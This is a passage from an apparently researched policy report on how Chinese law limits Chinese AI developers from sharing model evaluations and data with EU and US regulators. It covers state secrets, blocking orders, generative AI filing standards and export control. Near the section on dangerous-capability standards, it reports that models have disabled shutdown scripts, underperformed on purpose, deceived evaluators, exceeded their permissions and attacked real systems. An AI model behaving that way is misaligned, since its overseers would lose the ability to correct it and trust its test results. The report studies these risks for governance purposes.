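In the second case, the Commission received notice on 17 April 2026 of JD.com's plan to buy Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics stores. It opened an in-depth investigation on 28 May, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, because it suspected that Chinese subsidies might distort competition. Large deals of this kind can't close without the Commission's clearance, so JD.com had a strong reason to cooperate that Nuctech lacked.

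The Ministry of Justice issued its order on 19 August. The notice, only a few sentences long, covers the "relevant" cross-border investigative practices that the EU used on Chinese entities while investigating JD.com. It doesn't list the entities or the documents, so a company would have trouble telling which answers to the Commission were now forbidden. The ministry's spokesperson repeated the complaint about broad and unnecessary demands for information in China and threatened countermeasures if the EU persisted.

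MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong was more specific the next day. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports him saying that the EU had "arbitrarily demanded extensive information from relevant banking institutions in China" and that some of it was unrelated to the investigation. He also asked for more dialogue between the two governments. So the dispute seems to have been mainly about Chinese banks' records, and less about JD.com's own files.

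By then the Commission had set out its concerns in a formal statement to JD.com, in July. The company kept negotiating and, according to Reuters' *JD.com's Ceconomy concessions face criticism*, offered concessions in August, including access on fair terms to its European logistics for Ceconomy's smaller rivals.

On 3 November the Commission approved the takeover with conditions, some of which last ten years. It found that JD.com had received preferential financing, tax incentives and grants from China that were liable to distort the EU market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). The blocking order therefore didn't stop the investigation or the deal. It isn't clear how much the banks had handed over before August, or whether anyone obtained an exemption afterwards.

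### What the EU can demand from AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Act applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
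| 91 | Demand the documentation that the Act makes providers keep, and any other information needed to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a provider that refuses, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

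These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began a year earlier, but providers of models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if it has found the provider's documents insufficient or is investigating "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models.

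Article 91 covers full test reports, while Article 92 starts with API access and could extend to much deeper access. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its phrase "technical means" is broad and might include them. API access should cause the least trouble under Chinese law because the model stays where it is. A demand for source code or training records stored in China would be much more like the demands to Nuctech.

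In one respect, the AI Act creates a sharper conflict than the Foreign Subsidies Regulation did. Under that regulation, the Commission sent its demands for mailbox data to European subsidiaries, and lawyers could argue about what those subsidiaries could access. Under the AI Act, it sends demands to the model's provider, which for a Chinese model is usually a company in China. This simplifies the EU's case, because the provider undoubtedly has access to its own documents, but it places the demand directly on a Chinese company, which is what Beijing objects to.

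The Act offers a partial way round this. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office. If the copy is already in Europe, the Commission needn't request anything held in China. But sending the copy to Europe seems to fall under Zhou and colleagues' warning about sending files to an overseas affiliate in anticipation of a foreign authority's request, because the copy exists only so that a foreign authority can see it. A careful company would ask a Chinese regulator before sending it.

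Many Chinese developers won't face the problem yet. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public don't have to keep this documentation or appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

### How DeepSeek answered European regulators

European regulators had already tried to get information from a Chinese AI developer under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after the company's chatbot became popular worldwide. It gave DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data it collected, where the data came from, what it was for and whether it was stored in China.

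DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante called this completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for transferring it there. DeepSeek did none of these. In June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it.

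DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because the company hadn't warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek offered binding commitments to improve the warnings, and the authority closed the case around the turn of the year. The settlement may have been easier to reach because it only required DeepSeek to change what users see, not to provide files from China.

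Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from complying, whereas DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's argument would be hard to repeat under the AI Act, which expressly covers foreign providers. Beijing did not have to intervene in the DeepSeek case, since the company refused on its own and Decree No. 835 did not yet exist.

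### Whether China would block an AI demand

As of December 2026, China isn't publicly known to have blocked any foreign demand for information about an AI model. The orders on Nuctech and JD.com concern subsidies, and MOFCOM's order of 2 May concerns oil sanctions. The Commission also isn't publicly known to have made a formal demand to a Chinese developer under Articles 91 or 92, so China may have had no such demand to block.

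Simmons & Simmons thinks that the EU courts' final position on data held abroad, and any foreign backlash against it, could also affect AI law. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* had pointed out that the Chinese decree's wording could cover European subsidy controls and disclosure orders, which the Nuctech case later confirmed.

The ministry's stated reasons suggest which AI demands would be at risk. It objected to the breadth of the demands, the location of the information and, in both cases, pressure on banks that weren't under investigation. Beijing would more easily tolerate a request for the safety test reports of one model sold in Europe than a request for all internal email about its training, or for records from the developer's cloud provider. But the ministry applied the factors in Article 6 without publishing detailed reasoning, so a developer can't safely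 assume that it would allow a narrow demand. The ministry would have much less reason to object to a test the developer had invited, because nobody would be compelled to take part.

The Commission is unlikely to accept a Chinese order as an excuse. At the Nuctech hearing, its lawyers argued that businesses active on the European market must follow the bloc's rules (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). A developer could apply to the Ministry of Justice for an exemption and show the Commission that it had tried, which Nuctech's subsidiaries failed to do in 2024. If the ministry refused, the developer would have to choose between a European fine, or even an order to withdraw the model, and the risk of penalties in China. Withdrawal would work for an app or an API, but the Commission couldn't recall weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

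## State secrets and counter-espionage rules

A company that ignores a blocking order or exports data without approval mainly risks fines and lost business. Giving state secrets to a foreign body is a crime, and under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law the sentence can be life imprisonment.

Two laws matter most for AI testing. The revised State Secrets Law, in effect since May 2024, governs classified information. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in effect since July 2023, also covers unclassified material related to national security.

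### How information becomes a state secret

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter bearing on national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Such matters can include science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the earlier law's broad definition.

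Officials use detailed lists of what is secret in each field. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection writes these lists, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. Under the administration's 2025 classification rules, a list circulates only among those it concerns, and can itself be secret. A private developer may therefore be unable to check whether a list covers, say, a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

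The full Chinese text, in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), sets three levels:

| Level | Harm if the secret leaks | Usual time limit | Which state bodies can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city |
| Confidential | Some | 10 years | Central, provincial and city |

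These bodies can also authorise others to classify information, for up to five years in most cases. One ground for authorisation is that an organisation regularly produces secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over the past three years.

The employee handling a matter proposes its secrecy level, time limit and permitted readers, and the head of the organisation, or someone the head has appointed, approves the proposal. The State Council's implementing regulation (Decree No. 786, in force since September 2024) requires both steps when the secret first arises. An organisation that produces listed information but can't classify it must protect it immediately and ask a body that can classify it to do so.

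Anyone in these organisations who summarises, compiles or elaborates on a state secret must classify the new document too, and needs no special authority to do so.

The classification duties apply to state bodies and to organisations that handle state secrets. A private developer with no classified work does not have these duties, but it must protect any state secret it comes across, as must every company and citizen. The 2025 rules also exclude some information from classification, including trade secrets and anything already lawfully public.

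### Classifying information after the fact

Officials can later classify information that nobody initially marked as secret. If a matter meets the law's general test but is not on any list, the organisation must give it a provisional secrecy level and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide. A higher body can also classify something that a lower one left unclassified.

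Data can become secret as it accumulates. If a collection becomes precise or large enough to meet the general test, the organisation has to protect it and ask the central ministry for that field to decide whether it is secret. For example, a thousand transcripts in which a model finds weaknesses in water companies' networks could together show where China's infrastructure is vulnerable, even if each transcript is harmless on its own.

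The procedure for suspected leaks poses the greatest risk to a developer. Investigators can ask the secrecy administration to determine whether the leaked material was a state secret, so material can be ruled secret after it has left the country. The administration has 30 days to reply and can extend the deadline by another 30. Time spent consulting experts doesn't count. The administration must apply the secrecy laws and the lists of secret matters, but the suspect may never have seen the lists.

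Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, a person can be convicted of supplying state secrets abroad even if the material had no secrecy mark, provided they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security. The interpretation also covers "intelligence", which it defines as unpublished matters that bear on national security and interests. Under both the interpretation and the 2025 rules, sharing published information is much safer legally than sharing unpublished information.

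### The wider definition of espionage

Until 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law covered stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing "state secrets or intelligence". The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* added "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) points out that the revised law doesn't define this category, so the Chinese authorities decide what falls into it.

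Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law covers foreign institutions other than intelligence agencies, as well as people in China who collude with them. CAISI's status as a testing body therefore wouldn't put it outside this law, though it might put it outside Article 36 of the Data Security Law.

Providing material is an offence only if it is done "illegally". A developer that had obtained every approval it needed to share its test results wouldn't meet that condition. One that skipped a required security assessment for important data might, and a breach of data rules could then become an espionage case. The law doesn't attach the same condition to "steal", "pry into" and "buy", so a foreign tester who paid an employee for unreleased results would be at much greater risk than one who received them through the company's legal department.

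### Three kinds of test result

The two laws would treat these results very differently:

| Test result | Likely status | Prospects for sharing it with a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| A private developer's benchmark scores | Not a state secret unless they draw on classified work | Good, subject to the data rules |
| A state laboratory's findings on biological or cyber capability | Possibly a state secret or a work secret | Uncertain until a secrecy review is complete |
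| A test of a model used by the government or military | Probably a state secret if it reveals how officials use the model or where it fails | Very poor |

A private developer's evaluation scores can be commercially valuable without being state secrets. But a developer that takes on classified government work must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the employees on the project must normally be Chinese citizens. If it also does civilian work, it would need to keep its civilian test records separate to show a foreign tester that they contain nothing classified.

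If a state laboratory found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the finding would concern science and technology, and perhaps national security. If no secrecy list covered it, the laboratory would have to treat it as secret while waiting for a ruling, which could take about a month. A finding that the model does badly at the same task would be easier to release because leaking it would do little harm.

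Under the 2025 rules, a new result should not become secret because of its link to classified content unless it summarises, compiles or elaborates on that content. A public model's score on a public test therefore should not become secret just because the army uses that model. Results from testing the army's own version could be secret, particularly if they showed which prompts made it fail.

### Why state testers are more tightly bound

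The implementing regulation for the state secrets law requires state-run evaluators to review information item by item for secrets before publishing it. A private developer that does no classified work has no such duty under the secrets law, though data law may require other checks.

State testers must also protect work secrets, which are unclassified information that would cause some harm if leaked. Central government bodies write lists of work secrets for their own fields and file them with the secrecy administration. An unpublished ranking of companies' models, or a ministry's plan for its next round of tests, could easily qualify. Managers and staff responsible for a serious leak can face disciplinary action.

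Foreign businesses worried about "work secrets" when the category entered the State Secrets Law in 2024. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly binds government staff. CBL Translations' *China Law Library* notes that later agency rules could widen it, but that work secrets get weaker protection than state secrets because their disclosure does less damage. The category is a minor concern for a private developer, but it could cover much of the material that a foreign government would request from a state tester like CAICT.

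Managers at state bodies also have a personal reason for caution. The rules punish them both for failing to classify information and for classifying it unnecessarily, but only if the consequences are serious. A leak to a foreign government would clearly be serious, whereas few people would notice if a safety report was withheld.

Chinese law lets state bodies give state secrets to foreign recipients, an option that private firms without classified work lack. The state body must follow national secrecy rules, assess the transfer, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure the recipient keeps to it. A state laboratory with strong political backing could therefore share more than any private company. But CAISI would have to accept Chinese secrecy conditions, and top secret documents generally can't leave the country.

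### Limits on people

Staff who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Restrictions continue after these employees leave their jobs, as Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) sets out. During a cooling-off period they can't take certain jobs or travel freely, and their duty to keep the secrets has no end date. Those who travel must have secrecy training and report on their time abroad.

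Reported limits on AI specialists go further than these rules. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Bloomberg, as relayed by InternetUA on 29 September 2026, reported that officials had restricted travel by top specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. It also reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission even for short trips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the restrictions to cover more people. They linked them to fears of losing talent and technology, which increased after Meta bought the AI company Manus.

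The legal basis for these limits isn't obvious. The State Secrets Law covers employees in posts that involve secrets, but most engineers at private companies don't hold such posts, and neither do their children. Officials may be relying on the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which has a broader provision covering people who might endanger national security.

A newer regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets MOFCOM and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, translated by Sinocism). The order sets no maximum length for this ban, though it limits the other exit bans in the same article to three years. Officials don't have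 to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the order gives China a "wide remit" and that only cases will show how it is used. By 6 November, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban. This part of the order should not cover an engineer who has broken no trade rule, but it could cover someone who sent model weights abroad without a required licence.

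Travel limits could be a bigger obstacle to a joint test than restrictions on documents. Evaluators often need the developer's engineers to explain how a model works or why a test failed. If those engineers can't travel, the foreign team has to visit China or work by video, and Chinese officials can supervise both more easily than meetings abroad.

### Whether Decree No. 834 bans gathering information

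In April 2026 China published State Council Decree No. 834, a regulation on supply chain security. Some readers took it as a new ban on research by foreigners. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, describes Article 13 as an explicit prohibition on unauthorised investigations and information gathering. Steptoe, in *Two Regulations, One Direction*, interprets the article as a reference to existing laws that creates no separate prohibition.

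Steptoe's reading fits the text better. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), Article 13 applies to people who collect supply chain information "in violation of laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules, or relevant state provisions". The authorities are to deal with them "in accordance with the law", and the article sets no penalty of its own. But "relevant state provisions" is open-ended, and a foreign tester might not know all the provisions it covers.

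Most model testing, such as asking a model to write malware, has little to do with the developer's supply chain. Questions about which chips trained the model, who owns the data centre or which contractor labelled the data are much closer to the decree's subject. CAISI could leave these questions out of a safety test without losing much, and a Chinese developer would then be more likely to cooperate.

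If a foreign government used test results to ban a Chinese model, Beijing might call the ban discriminatory and investigate under Article 14 of the decree. MOFCOM has had procedures for supply chain investigations since June 2026, according to Akin Gump's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026).

### Does vagueness deter more than the law forbids?

NCSC (2023), the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that under the new espionage law "any documents, data, materials, or items" could be considered relevant to China's national security. It named academics and researchers among those at risk. NCSC's job is to warn Americans about foreign threats, so it had reason to stress the worst-case reading of the law. But Steptoe, which advises companies that want to keep working in China, also expects Chinese suppliers to cooperate less with foreign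 inquiries, even legal ones.

A state-backed Chinese laboratory can publish unwelcome findings about AI risks despite the secrecy rules, at least in summary and about models already in use. CAICT publishes evaluations, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published on the most sensitive subjects. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of Chinese and foreign models for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had passed its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks.

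Cost, lack of interest and the risk of bad publicity are likelier reasons than fear of secrecy law why so few Chinese companies publish safety results. Many of the companies that don't publish these results do publish their models' weights, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared revealing what the models can do.

Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in private, so court records don't show how often prosecutors use these laws against people who share AI research. The Ministry of State Security does publicise some investigations. Steptoe cites one in which a rare earth company's sensitive data went abroad illegally. The case shows that the ministry will treat a company's commercial data as a counter-espionage matter. Rare earth technology, like some AI technology, is subject to export controls.

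The rules probably deter sharing most when the findings are unpublished and concern dangerous capabilities, especially if the recipient is the US government. CAISI would most want these results, and publishing them first would be irresponsible. A state laboratory could ask the secrecy administration for a ruling. The law doesn't give that right to a private company without classified work, so it might have no official way to find out beforehand whether sharing a finding would be a crime.

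## Generative AI rules and the model filing system

Chinese companies publish few safety results, but they give far more to their own government. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China, it must normally test the service and file the results with the internet regulator, the CAC. A foreign government that wanted these results could ask the CAC or the company for them.

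The filing rules require the officials who receive the test results to keep them confidential, but they don't expressly stop the company from sharing its own copy. CAISI would learn little from that copy about its main concerns, such as whether a model can help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, because the tests mostly measure whether the model produces illegal or politically sensitive content.

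### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and are still the basis for model filing as of December 2026.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services sold through an API. According to AGORA's English text, Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

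Under this exemption, a developer doesn't have to file a model before CAISI tests it if only CAISI can query it, because the model isn't then a service to the Chinese public. The same applies to a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad. A version without safeguards would probably fail the content tests for filing, but it doesn't have to pass them if the mainland public can't use it.

The exemption also seems to cover pre-release access to a model that the company plans to launch in China later. But the company would be showing the model to an American agency before its own regulator had reviewed it, and few companies would risk that without asking the CAC. The exemption lifts only the duties in the Measures, so the data rules still apply, and sending the weights abroad may require an export licence.

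Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms. The phrase covers services that could shape what people think or move them to act together, which is broad enough to include most public chatbots. Article 17 doesn't mention a separate filing for generative AI services, but the CAC runs model filing on the authority of the Measures.

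Officials can ask for more information after a service launches. Under Article 19, a provider must cooperate with inspections by explaining the sources and types of its training data, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't mention model weights, though an inspector could argue that a particular inspection required access to them. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend its service.

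Article 19 also limits what officials can do with this information. Everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection must keep state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information confidential, and must not leak them or "unlawfully provide" them to others. The word "unlawfully" leaves room for authorised sharing, but the Measures don't specify who could authorise it or whether the developer would have to agree.

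### From self-assessment to public listing

A filing begins with a safety assessment, which the developer can do itself or hire an outside agency to do. The most detailed public instructions are in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in February 2024. The assessor checks the service against each requirement and records whether the service conforms, doesn't conform or falls outside the requirement.

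The developer must attach evidence for each finding of "conforms". If the service doesn't conform, the developer explains why and describes any other measure that achieves the same effect. A developer can therefore report failures and conclude that the service meets the requirements only in part, although regulators don't have to accept this. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. In some cases, one person can fill two of these roles.

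The developer submits the report with its filing to the local CAC office, usually the provincial one. After the local review, the national CAC conducts its own review and completes the filing. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an* (备案), normally means putting something on record, but this procedure works much like a licence because the review comes before the public launch. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

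The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then adds the service to a public list. By 31 October 2026 the list had 1,245 services, including 133 added in September and October, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It had 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The list identifies each service but doesn't include its test results.

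Applications that only call a model already on the list go through a lighter procedure, called registration, at the local office. This registration is unrelated to the registration of technology exports under Announcement No. 48. Local offices had registered 955 such applications by the end of October. An application must show its users which model it runs on, along with the filing or registration number.

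The totals count services, so they don't show how many separate models the CAC has reviewed. They also exclude models that a laboratory uses only internally. The filing system doesn't require developers to submit anything about those models, though the Chinese government may know a lot about them through other channels.

### What the tests require

The current test requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. An English translation is available as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Like other GB/T standards, it is voluntary, but one of the purposes listed in its introduction is to support filing. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard.

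GB/T 45654-2025 keeps the 31 risks that TC260-003 had listed, in the same five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
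| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

The developer writes its own questions and updates them at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content, which it updates weekly. The main tests changed little between the two documents:

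| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | Bank of at least 2,000 questions; at least 90% of answers acceptable in each of three samples of 1,000 or more, checked by people, keywords and a classification model | Same bank size and pass rate, but two samples of 1,000 or more, one checked by people and one by software |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; sample of at least 300; at least 95% refused | Same |
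| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500; sample of at least 300; no more than 5% refused | Same |
| Training data checked by people | At least 4,000 items; at least 96% acceptable | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images; at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | At least 10% of the data; at least 98% acceptable | At least 10% of each type; at least 98% acceptable |

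The newer standard also calls for question banks that cover every language and content type the service offers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A developer must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", a Chinese regulatory category for content that is undesirable but not always unlawful.

These figures don't all have the same force. In GB/T 45654-2025, the main text sets the 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources, while the question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 made the sample sizes and pass rates mandatory for anyone following it, but only recommended the size of the question banks.

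### What a passing score means

A model can pass the filing tests by refusing to answer. If a tester asks how to make a nerve agent and the model declines, it passes, whether or not it could have answered correctly. The national standard measures the model's output before any later processing, so a filter applied afterwards shouldn't improve the score. But the model keeps its refusal training, so the test doesn't give testers access to the model without its safeguards.

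The test includes questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Developers can't pass this part by making the model refuse every sensitive question, so they have to train it to give answers that regulators will accept.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include hacking, biological weapons or a model escaping human control. A question about making a bomb could count under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws". But the standard sets no minimum number of questions on weapons, so a developer could fill those categories entirely with political questions.

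Even if the developer included dangerous questions, the overall pass rate could hide how the model answered them. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concerned weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and lose only one percentage point.

Comparing companies' scores would also be difficult, because each company writes its own questions. A score of 97% on an easy question bank may be worse than 92% on a hard one. A foreign government would need the questions and answers as well as the scores.

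Enforcement after launch seems to have similar priorities. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026).

### Standards for dangerous capabilities and loss of control

TC260-003 briefly mentioned the dangers that concern foreign testers. It advised developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It specified no test for these dangers, and GB/T 45654-2025 dropped the passage.

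The subject has since reappeared, in more detail, in guidance outside the filing standard. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may seize system permissions, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also covers autonomous cyber attacks and the possibility of self-improving AI developing beyond human control.

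The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models as opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, which is a reasonable argument for independent testing. As with an earlier version, a body under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). So the regulator's own experts know about these risks, even though the filing standard doesn't test for them.

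The industry standard YD/T 7173-2026, in force since 1 November 2026, is more practical but has a different focus. CAICT drafted it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. It asks organisations to grade the risks of their AI systems at four levels, keep the systems controllable and arrange independent audits of their models. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (Song 宋, 2026) gives examples of the standard's most serious risk level: a halt to an organisation's key business, a leak of critical data, or severe damage to its property or reputation. These are harms to an organisation, whereas CAISI's biological tests concern possible mass casualties.

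Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that Chinese methods for testing high-risk autonomous capabilities still needed improvement. CAICT's own tests had found that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and for China to explore joint evaluations with other countries. CAICT is a state-run tester, but it answers to the industry ministry and can't change what the CAC requires in a filing.

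The Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk framework comes closest to what CAISI measures, but it is voluntary and isn't part of model filing.

In October 2025 the Standing Committee of China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a provision on AI safety and development, effective 1 January 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (October 2025). The provision commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It doesn't itself require developers to test for particular dangers, and it doesn't cover sharing results abroad.

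The amendment could still matter because a law outranks the Interim Measures. Critics have questioned the CAC's legal basis for some of its rules, and a future rule on frontier testing could now cite a statute that mentions AI risk assessment. A general AI law might go further, but in July 2026 China's economic planners were still talking about speeding up its drafting.

### Asking for the filing dossier

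A foreign government reading a filing dossier would learn the most about how the developer builds and controls its service. The assessment report should contain the scores, the evidence behind them and the developer's explanation of any failures. It should also show how the developer selected and filtered its training data, and how it plans to handle problems after launch. Published safety scores rarely include that much detail. If the developer kept the full transcripts, a foreign tester could use them to check the developer's judgements and see how the model responds to pressure on political subjects.

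A foreign government would have difficulty getting filed materials from the CAC, because CAC officials owe the developer confidentiality under Article 19 and the government's copy might also count as a work secret. A formal agreement between governments could make the transfer lawful, especially if the developer consented, but the Measures contain no procedure for this.

The developer is in a better position, because nothing in the Interim Measures, TC260-003 or GB/T 45654-2025 expressly forbids it to give its own report to a foreign government. Article 6 of the Measures encourages international exchanges "in an equal and mutually beneficial way". This is a statement of policy, so it wouldn't excuse a breach of another law, but a developer could cite it when asking officials for permission.

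The clearest limits in the generative AI rules concern users' data. Article 11 of the Measures prohibits providers from illegally giving users' inputs and usage records to others. Stricter rules for AI services that imitate human companions, in force since July 2026, bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). These limits shouldn't affect most of a filing report, because the developer can write the test questions itself and run them without real users.

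The rules on data, state secrets and export control still apply to the developer's copy, as they would to any other test report.

The risk of sharing some parts of the dossier probably outweighs their value to a foreign tester. The keyword library and the political questions would show in detail what a company thinks Chinese censors want it to block, and Beijing might object to that disclosure even though the company wrote the material itself. Comments or test questions from regulators would be even riskier to share, because they could be work secrets.

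Older reports may also discuss chips, because TC260-003 required developers to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was secure and stable. GB/T 45654-2025 omits this requirement. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which enforces chip export controls, so a developer would have good reason to remove the discussion of chips before sending CAISI a report.

A developer could send CAISI a shorter version with its methods, its overall scores and a selection of non-political questions and answers. CAISI could use it to judge how carefully the developer tests its models. CAISI would have to ask for separate test results to learn whether the model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Filing doesn't require such tests, so the developer may never have run them.

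## Export control before October 2026: the TikTok and Manus deals

Sending a model's weights abroad can count as exporting technology, unlike sharing a filing report. China controls technology exports through two systems. One covers items with military uses, and the other covers commercial technology through the technology export catalogue. Before the October 2026 draft, neither system listed general-purpose AI models by name.

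Beijing still had a decisive say in two prominent deals involving AI technology. It used the catalogue against the forced sale of TikTok's US business and investment law against Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

### The Export Control Law and dual-use items

The Export Control Law has applied since December 2020 to military products, nuclear items and "dual-use items", which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. A State Council regulation, in force since December 2024, sets out the procedure for dual-use items.

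Under Article 2 of the *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (China Justice Observer, 2020), a company exports a controlled item, which can be technical data, when it moves the item out of mainland China or provides it to a foreign organisation or person. An engineer in Beijing who explains a controlled technique to an American visitor is therefore exporting it. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (CSET translation, 2026) also counts donation, exhibition, cooperation and assistance as exports, so a free joint test could also be an export.

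MOFCOM keeps a list of dual-use items that need an export licence. With the State Council's approval, it can also put temporary controls on unlisted technology for two years, and extend them twice. A catch-all rule in Article 12 of the law also requires a licence for any technology, listed or not, if the exporter knows, should know or is told by MOFCOM that the export may endanger national security or help someone commit terrorism or build weapons of mass destruction.

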